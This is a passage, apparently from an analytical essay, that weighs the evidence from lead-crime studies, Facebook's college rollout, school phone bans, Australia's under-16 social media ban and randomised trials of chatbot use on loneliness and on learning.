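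The Swedish and Rhode Island results are hard to reconcile. VerBruggen reports that in Sweden, reducing lead had little detectable effect on crime once a neighbourhood's average was below about 7 micrograms per decilitre. Most Rhode Island children were below that level, yet Aizer and Currie found their largest effect there. Both findings could be right if some Swedish children had levels much higher than their neighbourhood's average, or if American children are more vulnerable; otherwise, at least one estimate is wrong.

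Even so, no single confounder could easily explain results from such different settings. Whatever made cities near refineries violent in the 1920s probably didn't also affect boys living beside busy roads in Rhode Island. Feigenbaum and Muller found that the cities with lead pipes weren't the ones that later received the most lead from petrol (correlation −0.13). Together, these studies are much better evidence that lead can increase crime than the matching national curves.

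### From an effect to a share of the crime decline

Knowing that lead affects individuals isn't enough to work out how much of a national fall in crime came from lower lead exposure. Reyes's method removes changes in crime common to every state, so the estimated effect doesn't depend on the national decline. Reyes then multiplied that effect by the national fall in exposure to estimate how much that fall contributed to the decline in crime. This assumes that differences between states are a reliable guide to what happens when lead falls everywhere at once.

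The calculation gave a 56% fall in violent crime between 1992 and 2002, when the actual fall was 34%. That is possible if other things were pushing crime up, but Reyes also attributes a 29% fall to legal abortion and 23% to police, prisons and other factors. The three add up to 108%, more than all the violent crime there was. If they compound instead, they would have left 24% of the original crime, and some unknown factor would have had to multiply that by 2.7 to reach the level police recorded. It's more likely that at least one of the estimates is too high.

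The share of the rise in crime attributed to lead also depends on how researchers measure exposure. Using the lead in each gallon of petrol, Reyes calculated that lead would have raised violent crime by 28% between 1972 and 1992, about a third of the actual 83% rise. When Reyes used the lead burned per person, which accounts for the growth in driving, the estimate was 91%, slightly more than the entire rise.

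Applying an effect outside the range where researchers measured it can give absurd results. American children's average blood lead fell by about 13 micrograms per decilitre between the late 1970s and the turn of the century. If each microgram added 57% to a boy's original risk of detention, as in Rhode Island, lead alone would have made boys in the 1970s more than eight times as likely to be detained.

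Interference complicates the sum further. Suppose a state has 200 places in juvenile detention and always fills them. Boys with more lead might be much more likely to occupy one, and a study comparing boys would correctly detect this, but removing the lead would leave the total at 200. If one teenager stays out of a drug gang because he has better self-control, the gang may recruit someone else. Interference can also make the total effect larger than a comparison of individuals suggests, since preventing a shooting also prevents any revenge attack it would have provoked.

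Feigenbaum and Muller decline to estimate lead's share of the later fall in crime. They cite an objection from Philip Cook and John Laub that violent crime rose and fell at about the same time across birth cohorts, though Nevin's arrest figures for 16- and 22-year-olds are evidence against this. VerBruggen reports that Higney and colleagues put lead's share of the 1990s fall in homicide at 0–5% when they relied on the strongest studies, even though these all found that lead does harm.

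### Records kept for other reasons

All of this research depended on records kept for other purposes. Feigenbaum and Muller took their pipe data from an 1897 manual of waterworks and their acidity data from a 1952 survey of water for industry. Reyes used fuel surveys and oil-industry sales reports, then checked them against a national health survey that had tested people's blood from 1976 to 1980. In that survey, each extra gram of lead per gallon of petrol was associated with 3.3 more micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Without those tests, Reyes would have had to assume that the lead in petrol reached children.

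The studies also needed records of outcomes. The first children to drink from many of the lead pipes grew up in the 1900s and 1910s, but usable city homicide counts began only in 1921. The Census Bureau had called its earlier counts "incorrect and absolutely misleading". Rhode Island was unusual in testing over 70% of children by the age of 18 months, when national screening rates were between 22% and 30%. Many other places tested only children whom doctors suspected of having lead poisoning, so a similar study there would have had no other children to compare them with.

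Facebook's gradual launch across American colleges left a comparable record of who had access and when. For chatbots, researchers would need the dates on which each model or feature reached each group of users, a measure of how much they used it, and a lawful way to link both to school or health records. A company that deletes old usage logs may make the comparison impossible.

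## Natural experiments on social media and chatbots

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges a few at a time, and students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this gradual launch to study what happened to students' mental health when Facebook arrived at their college.

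### Facebook reaches the colleges

"Social Media and Mental Health" dates Facebook's launch at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of the site's front page, which used to list the newest colleges. It measures outcomes using more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health from 2000 to 2008, covering hopelessness, exhaustion, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. It combines the answers into an index of poor mental health, then compares how the index changed at colleges that had just got Facebook with how it changed at colleges that were still waiting.

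Facebook's arrival raised the index by 0.085 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to raising cases of depression from 25 to 27 per 100 students. The effect was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and more of those students started therapy or antidepressants.

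Nobody asked the students whether they used Facebook, so the estimate is an average over everyone at a college. This is an advantage for measuring a diffuse harm, because the average includes any effect on students who never joined. About 85% of students joined. If Facebook harmed only its members, the effect on each would be 0.10 SD. If it harmed only students who stayed off it, perhaps because they missed invitations to parties, the effect on each would be 0.57 SD, which Braghieri and colleagues consider implausibly large.

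"Social Media and Mental Health" suggests that Facebook worsened college students' mental health mainly by leading them to compare themselves unfavorably with other students. The effect was stronger among students who lived off campus, who were more likely to miss out on campus social life. After Facebook arrived, students also believed that their peers drank more, although reported drinking hardly changed.

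Their most quoted estimate is that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. This is much less certain than the 0.085 SD estimate, because it assumes that Facebook had the same effect in 2019 as in 2005 and that the effect doesn't build up with use. Their results suggest that it does, at least over the first two and a half years.

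### Harvard and the community colleges

Facebook went first to Harvard and other selective universities, and to places where its founders had heard of a competitor, so the order in which colleges got it was not random. Dean Eckles, a researcher who once worked for Facebook, examines this problem in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. Students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health than those at the latest, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues later found. Because the groups started so far apart, their mental health might not have followed parallel trends even without Facebook.

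The result also depends on both the earliest and the latest colleges on the list. Dropping the earliest colleges lowers the estimate to 0.059 SD, and dropping either group makes it statistically insignificant. So the study relies heavily on comparing students at places like Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges.

Braghieri and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, though Eckles replies that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some divergence. They also let each group of colleges follow its own straight-line trend, which lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.077 SD. The same adjustment removed most of Reyes's estimate for lead and violent crime, so the Facebook result is much less sensitive to it.

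The most convincing check compares students at the same college in the same semester. By early 2006, first-year students at Harvard had been able to use Facebook for one semester, and final-year students for more than three. Students with longer access had worse mental health, even after adjustment for their year of study. Differences between colleges can't explain this result, but it could still be misleading if the final year was unusually stressful at the colleges that got Facebook early.

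In response to a draft of Eckles's post, the three economists argued that leaving out the earliest colleges would shrink the estimate even if the effect were real, because their students had the longest exposure and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles accepts this as a point about the size of the average effect, but adds that more vulnerable students are less likely to have followed the same trend as everyone else. More precise dates would have helped, but to protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owners gave out only the semester in which each college got Facebook, so the researchers couldn't compare colleges that joined a few weeks apart.

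It is unclear how far these results apply to social media today, because the Facebook of 2004 had no algorithmically ranked feed and little video, and students used it on computers. Braghieri and colleagues argue that people still use social media to look at flattering pictures of other people's lives, and that ranked feeds on smartphones may have made the effect worse. They also acknowledge that comparisons may hurt less now that feeds contain more strangers and fewer classmates. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm a community's mental health, but it can't show what a recommendation algorithm adds. It is even less relevant to chatbots, which don't show users what their classmates are doing.

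### Taking phones out of schools

If phones harm teenagers, taking them away during the school day might help. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) compares American states that banned phones in schools with a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen to match trends before the bans. The latest version uses annual surveys up to 2025, when 21 states enforced a ban, and finds no evidence that mental health improved among 14- to 17-year-olds.

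These children had spent little time under a ban. In the May 2026 version, Saffer had two years of post-ban data for Florida and one each for Indiana and Louisiana. The survey runs from July to December, and Florida's ban began in July 2023, so some parents surveyed in the first "post-ban" year were describing children who hadn't yet returned to school. Adding the 2025 survey brought in many more states, but most had only just started their bans.

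Saffer also calculated that the smallest effect the May analysis had an 80% chance of detecting was about 3 percentage points for most measures of well-being. Facebook's arrival raised depression by 2 points, so the analysis would probably have missed the effect of a ban that reversed a harm of that size. Some of the results are still informative. The share of children with no difficulty making friends changed by −1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about −3.0 to +0.6. If the comparison between states is sound, bans didn't quickly produce a large improvement in friendships.

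A null result in the first year may also hide effects that change over time. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied schools that lock students' phones in magnetic pouches until the end of the day. They took adoption dates from the largest supplier's sales records and compared these schools with similar ones that didn't use pouches. The pouches clearly reduced phone use, with teachers reporting that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Students' well-being dropped by about 0.2 SD in the first year, but by the second year after adoption it was 0.16 SD higher than it would otherwise have been.

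Anyone who had stopped after a year would have concluded that the pouches did harm, and nearly all of Saffer's data come from that early period. The later improvement is less certain than the initial drop, because only schools that adopted pouches early have reached the second year, and those schools may differ from the rest. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate change over time from differences between schools. Saffer adds in ProMarket that their survey measured well-being at school, whereas the state comparison covered children's lives more generally. Students could become happier in class without becoming happier at home.

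A parents' campaign in Britain aims to reduce children's smartphone use throughout the day. Families who sign its pact agree not to give their children smartphones before the age of 14. Veramendi (2026), in *Smartphones and children's mental health*, compared English schools where at least a fifth of families signed with similar schools where very few did, and found that recorded social, emotional and mental health needs fell. Like a ban, the pact also changes what a child's friends do. But the parents chose to sign, and schools with many organised, worried parents may have been improving in other ways. School staff also decide which needs to record, and a campaign about children's mental health could affect their decisions.

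### Australia's ban and weak compliance

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. A team led by the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12–17 before the law took effect and three months after, and published the results in the *British Medical Journal*. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Of the adolescents, 15–19% said they used fake accounts and 9–29% said they used someone else's. Daily use was stable at ages 12–13, fell slightly at 14–15 and rose among those over 16.

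Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, is conducting a larger evaluation with researchers at Stanford, and the three-month results are similar. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10–15 were using social media as often in March as before the ban.

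The companies' account totals don't show how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and open another the next day. Saffer cites a figure of 4.7 million closed accounts, and the headline of iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* gives Meta's count for the first year.

Such weak compliance makes it almost impossible to learn from the ban whether social media harms children. Suppose having an account lowers a child's well-being by 0.1 SD. If the share of children with accounts falls by ten percentage points, only one child in ten benefits, and the average rises by

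0.10 × 0.1 SD = 0.01 SD

The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.01 SD takes a hundred times as many people as detecting one of 0.1 SD, or about 157,000 per group. If researchers split 408 adolescents into two equal groups, the difference between the groups would have to be about 0.28 SD for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a ten-point fall in account ownership to produce a difference that large, an account would have to lower well-being by 2.8 SD. The average account holder would then be worse off than 99.7% of children without an account.

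Researchers could try to estimate the effect of an account by dividing the ban's effect by the fall in account ownership, a method Feigenbaum and Muller used for lead pipes. Suppose the ban changed average well-being by zero, give or take 0.03 SD. Dividing by the ten-point fall gives an effect per account of zero, give or take 0.3 SD, which is compatible with both serious harm and a substantial benefit. Such a result would be fair evidence that the ban, as enforced, had little effect on the average child, but it would be little evidence of how harmful social media is.

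The division also assumes that the ban affected well-being only by closing accounts. The eSafety study casts some doubt on this because it found that parents had become less aware of what their children did online. A girl who now hides her account may be less likely to tell her mother about a bully. Children who kept their accounts may also have had fewer friends to talk to on them.

Another difficulty is that the law covered all Australian under-16s on the same day. The obvious comparison group is 16- and 17-year-olds, but many of them are friends with 15-year-olds, so the ban could change their social lives too. Using children in New Zealand as the comparison group would avoid most of that interference, as long as nothing else changed in only one of the two countries.

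*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports "no statistically significant change" in teenagers' use of AI chatbots after the ban. If they had switched from Instagram to companion chatbots, the ban could also have served as a natural experiment on chatbots.

### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-differences to study the companion chatbot Replika without relying on an outside event. They found Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and matched 1,984 of them with three comparison groups. One group posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third about films or cute animals. They matched users on how often they had posted, the words they used and how distressed they seemed.

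Software then classified each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that expressed loneliness rose by 0.44–0.58 percentage points, and the share that expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61–1.39 points. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One, who said "I feel like Replika is enough for me," no longer saw much need for friends.

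The "before" period ends when someone first posts about Replika. This is a serious weakness because people may have started using Replika long before they posted, and they may have started posting because something had gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues mention users' distress when Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play feature, and some people may have joined a forum to complain about that.

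Posting about Replika can also change the measurements. Someone who starts posting in a Replika forum and writes that Replika helps when they feel alone may add to the count of lonely posts without having become any lonelier.

The matching creates a subtler problem. On the study's scale, the loneliness expressed by Replika users barely changed (+0.03), but it fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47), so most of the apparent effect comes from people who didn't post about Replika. Suppose 4% of a typical Replika user's posts sound lonely, compared with 2% of other people's. To find a match, researchers have to pick other people who had an unusually lonely year, perhaps after a divorce. If those people recover and their share drops to 3% the next year, Replika users will seem one percentage point lonelier by comparison, even though they haven't changed. This effect, called regression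 to the mean, may not explain the whole result, but the study can't rule it out.

Yuan and colleagues accept that they can't establish causation, since unrecorded life events could have affected the results. They also warn that Reddit users who discuss their chatbots are probably more engaged than most users. The study justifies more research on companion chatbots, but it is weak evidence that they make people lonelier.

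### Chatbot bans, outages and retired models

Chatbots have no good equivalent of Facebook's college-by-college rollout, because ChatGPT opened to most of the world on the same day in November 2022. Researchers mostly have to rely on interruptions in access instead.

| Event | Possible comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 | Users just under 18 and users just over 18 | Younger users could lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, and many 18-year-olds were leaving school |
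| Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT suspended for about four weeks in spring 2023 | People in Italy and people in similar countries | Italians could use rival chatbots or get round the block, and news about privacy may have put some people off |
| A chatbot breaks down for a few hours | The same users on other days, or users elsewhere for whom it was night | Usually very little, though breakdowns may be more common at busy times |
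| A company retires a model | Users of the retired model and users of other models | A replacement arrived, and the users had chosen the old model for their own reasons |

Outages come closest to random assignment because nobody plans them. Researchers could use them to study how people cope when an assistant suddenly becomes unavailable. But a few hours without ChatGPT can't reverse the effects that two years of use may have had on someone's friendships, so researchers can't use an outage to measure a slow harm. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT lasted longer, but it began only four months after the launch, when few people could have come to depend on it.

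Retiring a model has the opposite problem, because the people most affected are those who were most attached to it. If they become miserable, that doesn't show that the chatbot was good for them. Smokers often feel worse in the first weeks after they quit, and students' well-being fell in the first year that their phones were locked in pouches. Researchers would need to follow the users long enough to see whether they recovered, and by then many would have got used to the replacement. The experiment would also compare one chatbot with another, rather than with no chatbot.

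Character.AI's ban is the most promising of the four, because it was meant to be permanent and applied to one age group. A survey of all teenagers would still be nearly useless. Suppose 5% of them used Character.AI regularly, half of those users stopped because of the ban, and stopping improved their well-being by 0.2 SD. The average teenager's well-being would rise by only 0.005 SD, and researchers would need about 630,000 people per group to detect it. If they surveyed only regular users, the average improvement would be 0.1 SD, and 1,600 people per group would be enough. The company has a list of those users, but outside researchers would need access to it and a measure of the users' well-being from before the ban.

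Researchers would also have to choose between comparing similar users and studying a long loss of access. A user who turned 18 in mid-November 2025 kept access, while one who turned 18 in mid-January 2026 lost it for about two months. These users are very similar, but two months is probably too short to reverse a slow harm. A 15-year-old lost access for about three years, but all the users who kept it were at least three years older.

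## Randomised trials of chatbot use

Researchers running a randomised trial create their own comparison group, so they don't have to wait for a ban or an outage. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group, so reverse causation can't explain a difference between the groups. A recent divorce, poverty or anything else that nobody thought to measure could explain it only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance is likely to produce.

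Randomisation protects only the comparison between the groups as first assigned. If more people drop out of one group than the other, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for ChatGPT, and some may give the answers they think the researchers want.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers measure two equal groups once, at the end of a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, they need this many people in each group:

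n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 0.84 more, four trials in five will produce a significant estimate.

| True effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |

Several chatbot trials have had about 100 people per group or fewer, so their null results rule out only large effects.

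### Asking people to start using a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and on average they did the task 6.6 days a week. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with about 78 people per group, an effect had to be at least 0.45 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

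After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. The temporary difference is hard to interpret, because wanting company could be a sign of loneliness or of a new interest in other people. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. The trial did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, so people who liked it may have answered both sets of questions favourably. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

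Ruo-Ning Li's team at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks either texting another new student every day, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. Sam expressed more empathy than the students did and eased negative moods, but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

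The human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in person before they started texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). A third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end, so some of the benefit may have come from the prospect of a new friend on campus. With about 100 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 SD between Sam and the journal.

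### Relief that lasts for minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) got more encouraging results by measuring loneliness immediately before and after a chat. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to the chatbot and 7.1 points after talking to a person. It rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing.

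Another experiment by the same researchers makes it less likely that the result came from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. They gave 1,381 people either a caring companion, a businesslike assistant or a chatbot that could do only simple tasks such as unit conversion. All three groups answered the same loneliness questions before and after. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, but didn't fall with the limited chatbot.

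The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. In a week-long experiment, people who chatted daily had an average loneliness score of 36.6 before each chat and 30.7 afterwards. A control group that only reported its loneliness averaged 37.1 on the second day and 35.0 on the third, so the chatbot users seem to have started each conversation about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, perhaps because participants found the daily check-ins supportive, as De Freitas and colleagues suggest.

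### Comparing one chatbot with another

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

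The link between heavier use and loneliness comes from a randomised trial but is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Suppose a fifth of them had a bad month, talked to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day instead of five, and ended up 0.5 SD lonelier than the rest for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Heavy users would then be 0.5 SD lonelier than light users, but average loneliness would be about the same in every assigned group, because each would contain about the same share of people having a bad month.

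The trial doesn't show that this happened. Everyone in it had a chatbot, so the null result could also mean that every version did the same amount of harm. To find out whether heavier use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to assign some people to use the chatbot more than others.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The 2,028 participants, a representative sample of British adults, each talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

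The warmer versions made people more attached. Participants' sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship was also about 6 points higher. Participants also found the warmer versions more engaging, but the difference shrank from 11 points at the first session to 4 points by the twentieth.

Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, from −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is much more informative than those of the smaller trials. Using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for a month probably changes the average adult's emotional health by no more than about 0.05 SD. But the trial had no randomised group without a chatbot, so it can't show how using either kind compares with using none.

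People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those assigned to discuss politics. This could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once. The politics group had better emotional health than these single-session users, and the personal group had about the same. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to a month of use or a single session, so this comparison could be confounded.

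Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, a possible sign of dependency. About 23% fitted this pattern, and the researchers estimated that a warmer version produced one extra case for every 23 people. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the test was one-sided (p = 0.025) and attachment rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some of the rise may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

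### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI assistants away from 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, a design also used in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram. Asking people to start using a chatbot doesn't show how it has affected those who already depend on one. All the participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% said they used it most often for productivity. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

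Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.099 SD less lonely (p = 0.028). They also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). The 0.13 SD rise in time spent socialising was not significant overall, though the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Emotional state, broader well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

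Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants displace small exchanges with other people, even when people don't use them for company. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Such answers made up only 7.7% of the written responses about social life, while 42% mentioned little or no change. The average effect could therefore come from a minority of users.

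Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had stuck to their assignment. The estimate of 0.099 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who did not. If those people gained nothing, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.12 SD.

A bigger problem is that 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. If the extra dropouts in the one-day group had become 0.5 SD less lonely than those who stayed, perhaps because they were busy with new friends, losing them could account for about 0.07 of the 0.10 SD difference. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

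Participants' expectations are another possible explanation, since someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel more connected to people. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem, because its members also had to give up AI briefly. Emotional state did not change, which is mildly reassuring, because people who wanted to please the researchers or were just glad of the money would probably have reported better moods too.

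Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD (p = 0.016). They also said they were using AI less, but usage records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference between the groups. The follow-up isn't independent confirmation, because it surveyed the same people, and by then 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the two-week group were missing.

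### How 625 people can reveal 0.1 SD

By the simple rule, Zhao and colleagues' trial was far too small. They had planned it to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. If they had measured loneliness only once, the standard error would have been 0.08 SD, and an estimate of 0.099 SD would not have been statistically significant.

But they measured loneliness once before the trial and four times during it. Some people are always lonelier than others, and comparing each person with their own earlier score removes most of that variation. Averaging several surveys also reduces the influence of a single bad day. If any two of a person's scores have a correlation of ρ, and there are k surveys after the first, the required sample is the simple one multiplied by

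(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k)

With ρ = 0.75 and k = 4, this is 0.31. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would then take about 490 people per group instead of 1,570. The standard error in this trial would fall to about 0.045 SD, which fits the reported p-value. Kirk and colleagues also adjusted for people's earlier scores, which helps explain their narrow intervals.

Even so, the trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD, and an estimate that barely reaches significance is likely to be too large. With a standard error of 0.045 SD, only estimates of at least 0.088 SD are significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about one such trial in five would find a significant reduction in loneliness, and the estimates from those trials would average 0.11 SD, more than twice the true effect.

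The 95% interval for the fall in loneliness runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Zhao and colleagues had registered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state, so they did not adjust the loneliness result for testing both. Adjusting would raise its p-value from 0.028 to 0.056. The trial is the best evidence so far that everyday use of AI assistants makes people slightly lonelier, but the true effect could easily be half the estimate, and the trial needs a larger replication.

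### Why the results differ

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Before and after each chat, and people with no chatbot | One week | Lower straight after chatting |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Three weeks | No significant difference |
| Li's team | Chatbot, another student or a journal | Two weeks | Lower only after texting a student |
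| Fang and colleagues | Different kinds of chatbot conversation | Four weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder chatbots | Four weeks | No discernible effect on social health, which included loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI assistants | Two weeks | About 0.10 SD lower after two weeks without AI |

These results can be reconciled, because a chatbot can leave someone less lonely than sitting alone would but lonelier than talking to a friend would. Suppose a chat with a bot lowers loneliness by two points and a chat with a friend lowers it by five. A bot chat that replaces time alone then leaves the person two points less lonely, while one that replaces a chat with a friend leaves them three points lonelier than they would have been. Overall, the bot reduces loneliness if fewer than 40% of its chats replace chats with a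 friend, and increases it if more do.

The trials also studied different kinds of users. Someone who talks to Replika for ten minutes a day because a researcher asked them to can leave the rest of their life unchanged, whereas regular ChatGPT users may have stopped asking other people for help. In the deactivation trial, loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, but daily time on ChatGPT made no difference. This would fit a habit that builds up over months, although people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

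The smaller trials would probably have missed an effect of 0.10 SD, so their results don't rule one out. The trial comparing warmer and colder chatbots was precise enough to detect a difference of that size, but it tested a different effect.

### Years of use, childhood and social norms

None of these trials assigned people to use a chatbot, or to go without one, for more than four weeks. Suppose daily use made people lonelier by a steady 0.1 SD a year. After four weeks, the difference would be less than 0.008 SD, and a simple trial would need about 265,000 people per group to detect it. After five years it would be 0.5 SD, and 63 people per group would be enough, but very few people would stick to their assigned group for that long.

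Early effects can also be the opposite of later ones, as when students' well-being fell in the first year of locked phone pouches and improved in the second. Two weeks without a chatbot, like an outage, can reveal only the harm that such a break can undo. Similarly, a trial that moved adults away from a busy road for two weeks would have shown very little about the harm from lead exposure when they were toddlers.

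The trials also provide little evidence about children, because the participants were adults, including first-year university students. A ten-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot may still be learning how to make friends and patch up a quarrel, which a 40-year-old already knows how to do. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign children to years of chatbot use to see whether it harms them.

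Changes in social norms are even harder to detect, because they affect both groups in a trial. Suppose people in an office have stopped asking one another questions because they ask ChatGPT instead. If a trial took ChatGPT away from a few randomly chosen employees, those employees could ask their colleagues for help again, but the colleagues might tell them to ask ChatGPT.

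## Tests of skill and learning after AI use

Researchers can test a skill directly, whereas to study loneliness they have to rely on what people say about themselves. But to detect harm to thinking, they have to test people without AI. A student who uses ChatGPT can hand in better essays every term while becoming a worse writer, and a school that marks only those essays will record an improvement.

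Tests of skill after AI use need a fair comparison group. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later gave 3.42 correct answers a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The AI may have held them back, or weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

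Random assignment removes that ambiguity. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that gave some pupils GPT-4 while they practised maths, then tested everyone without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at one school attended four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with a tutoring version that gave hints from teachers instead of answers. The table compares the two chatbot groups with the textbook group, using figures from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

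| | Practice problems, with AI | Test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | No better |

A school that looked only at the practice problems would have judged both chatbots a great success. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary one as a "crutch". The tutoring version avoided most of the damage, but pupils who used it became no better at maths, even though they did far better on the practice problems.

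The sessions lasted only six hours in total and covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. The trial therefore can't show whether pupils would have caught up later, or fallen further behind as new topics built on the ones they had missed.

### Programmers learning a new library

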